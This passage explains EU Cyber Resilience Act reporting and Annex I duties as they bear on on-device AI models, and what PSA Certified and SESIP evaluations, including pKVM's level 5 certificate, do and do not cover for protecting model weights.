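According to Markovic's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026), the manufacturer sends each report once, through a single platform that was running by mid-September. The platform passes the report to ENISA and the national response teams concerned.

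The duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities protects users' data more than developers' weights. Under the definition Brombach quotes, a vulnerability is actively exploited when reliable evidence shows that a malicious actor has abused it without the permission of the system's owner. A person who extracts the model from a camera they own has that permission, so the theft alone probably wouldn't count. If someone used the same flaw to watch other customers' recordings, the manufacturer would have to report it.

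Incidents inside a company count only if they compromise, or could compromise, devices in use. The theft of a firmware signing key would probably count, because the thief could use it against shipped devices, but the theft of weights from a training server probably would not.

The requirements that apply from 2027 are broader. As *Annex I — Essential cybersecurity requirements* summarizes them, a product must have secure default settings, protect data from unauthorized access and manipulation, and process only the data it needs. It must also reach customers without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements and definitions* (2025) reproduces two more duties that affect on-device models. The product must record access to data, with an opt-out for the user, and must let users permanently remove all their data. Saved prompts, cached images and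 any stored KV cache would fall under the removal duty, so the test plan should include a search for remaining copies after the user deletes everything.

Detailed technical standards are only starting to appear. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* reports that the first came out on November 18, 2026, with more than 30 others in preparation. This first standard sets general principles for a product's whole life, and later ones will add requirements for particular product categories. The Act covers microcontrollers and microprocessors.

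### What PSA Certified and SESIP test

PSA Certified is a certification program based on Arm's Platform Security Architecture. It mainly evaluates a chip's root of trust, the hardware and firmware that handle secure boot, keys and isolation. At level 1, a laboratory reviews a completed questionnaire. At level 2, the laboratory tests the root of trust against software attacks, and at level 3 it adds physical attacks such as voltage faults.

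The Security Evaluation Standard for IoT Platforms (SESIP) has five levels for evaluating the platforms on which companies build connected products. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Says Android pKVM Earns Highest Level of Security Assurance*, level 1 relies on self-assessment, while levels 4 and 5 require a rigorous evaluation. At level 2, evaluators try to break into the platform without its source code, and at level 3 they can also study the code. Level 5 includes AVA_VAN.5, the most demanding grade of vulnerability analysis in the Common Criteria, an international evaluation framework. At this grade, evaluators test whether the platform can resist attackers with a great deal of skill, time and money.

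Google announced pKVM's level 5 certificate on August 12, 2025. According to DEKRA's *Strengthening Digital Trust for IoT Devices* (2025), the testing company carried out the evaluation and TrustCB, a certification body, granted the certificate. The certificate is strong evidence that the evaluated version of pKVM can keep Android out of a protected virtual machine's memory.

A model deployment built on pKVM also depends on TrustZone's secure world, the virtual machine's kernel, the inference program, the accelerator's driver and the server that releases the model key. A flaw in any of these could expose the weights even if the hypervisor has none. A company that modifies the hypervisor, as ASGARD's developers did, can't rely on pKVM's certificate to cover its own version.

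A certified chip has the same limitation. The laboratory evaluates it with particular settings, but the product manufacturer chooses the settings that ship. If the manufacturer leaves readout protection off, the certificate remains valid even though anyone with a debugger can copy the model.

An assessor should compare the finished unit with the certificate's list of evaluated functions, version numbers and required settings. Where they match, the assessor need not repeat the laboratory's attacks on the certified part. Everything outside the list still needs testing, including the way the product's own firmware uses the certified functions.
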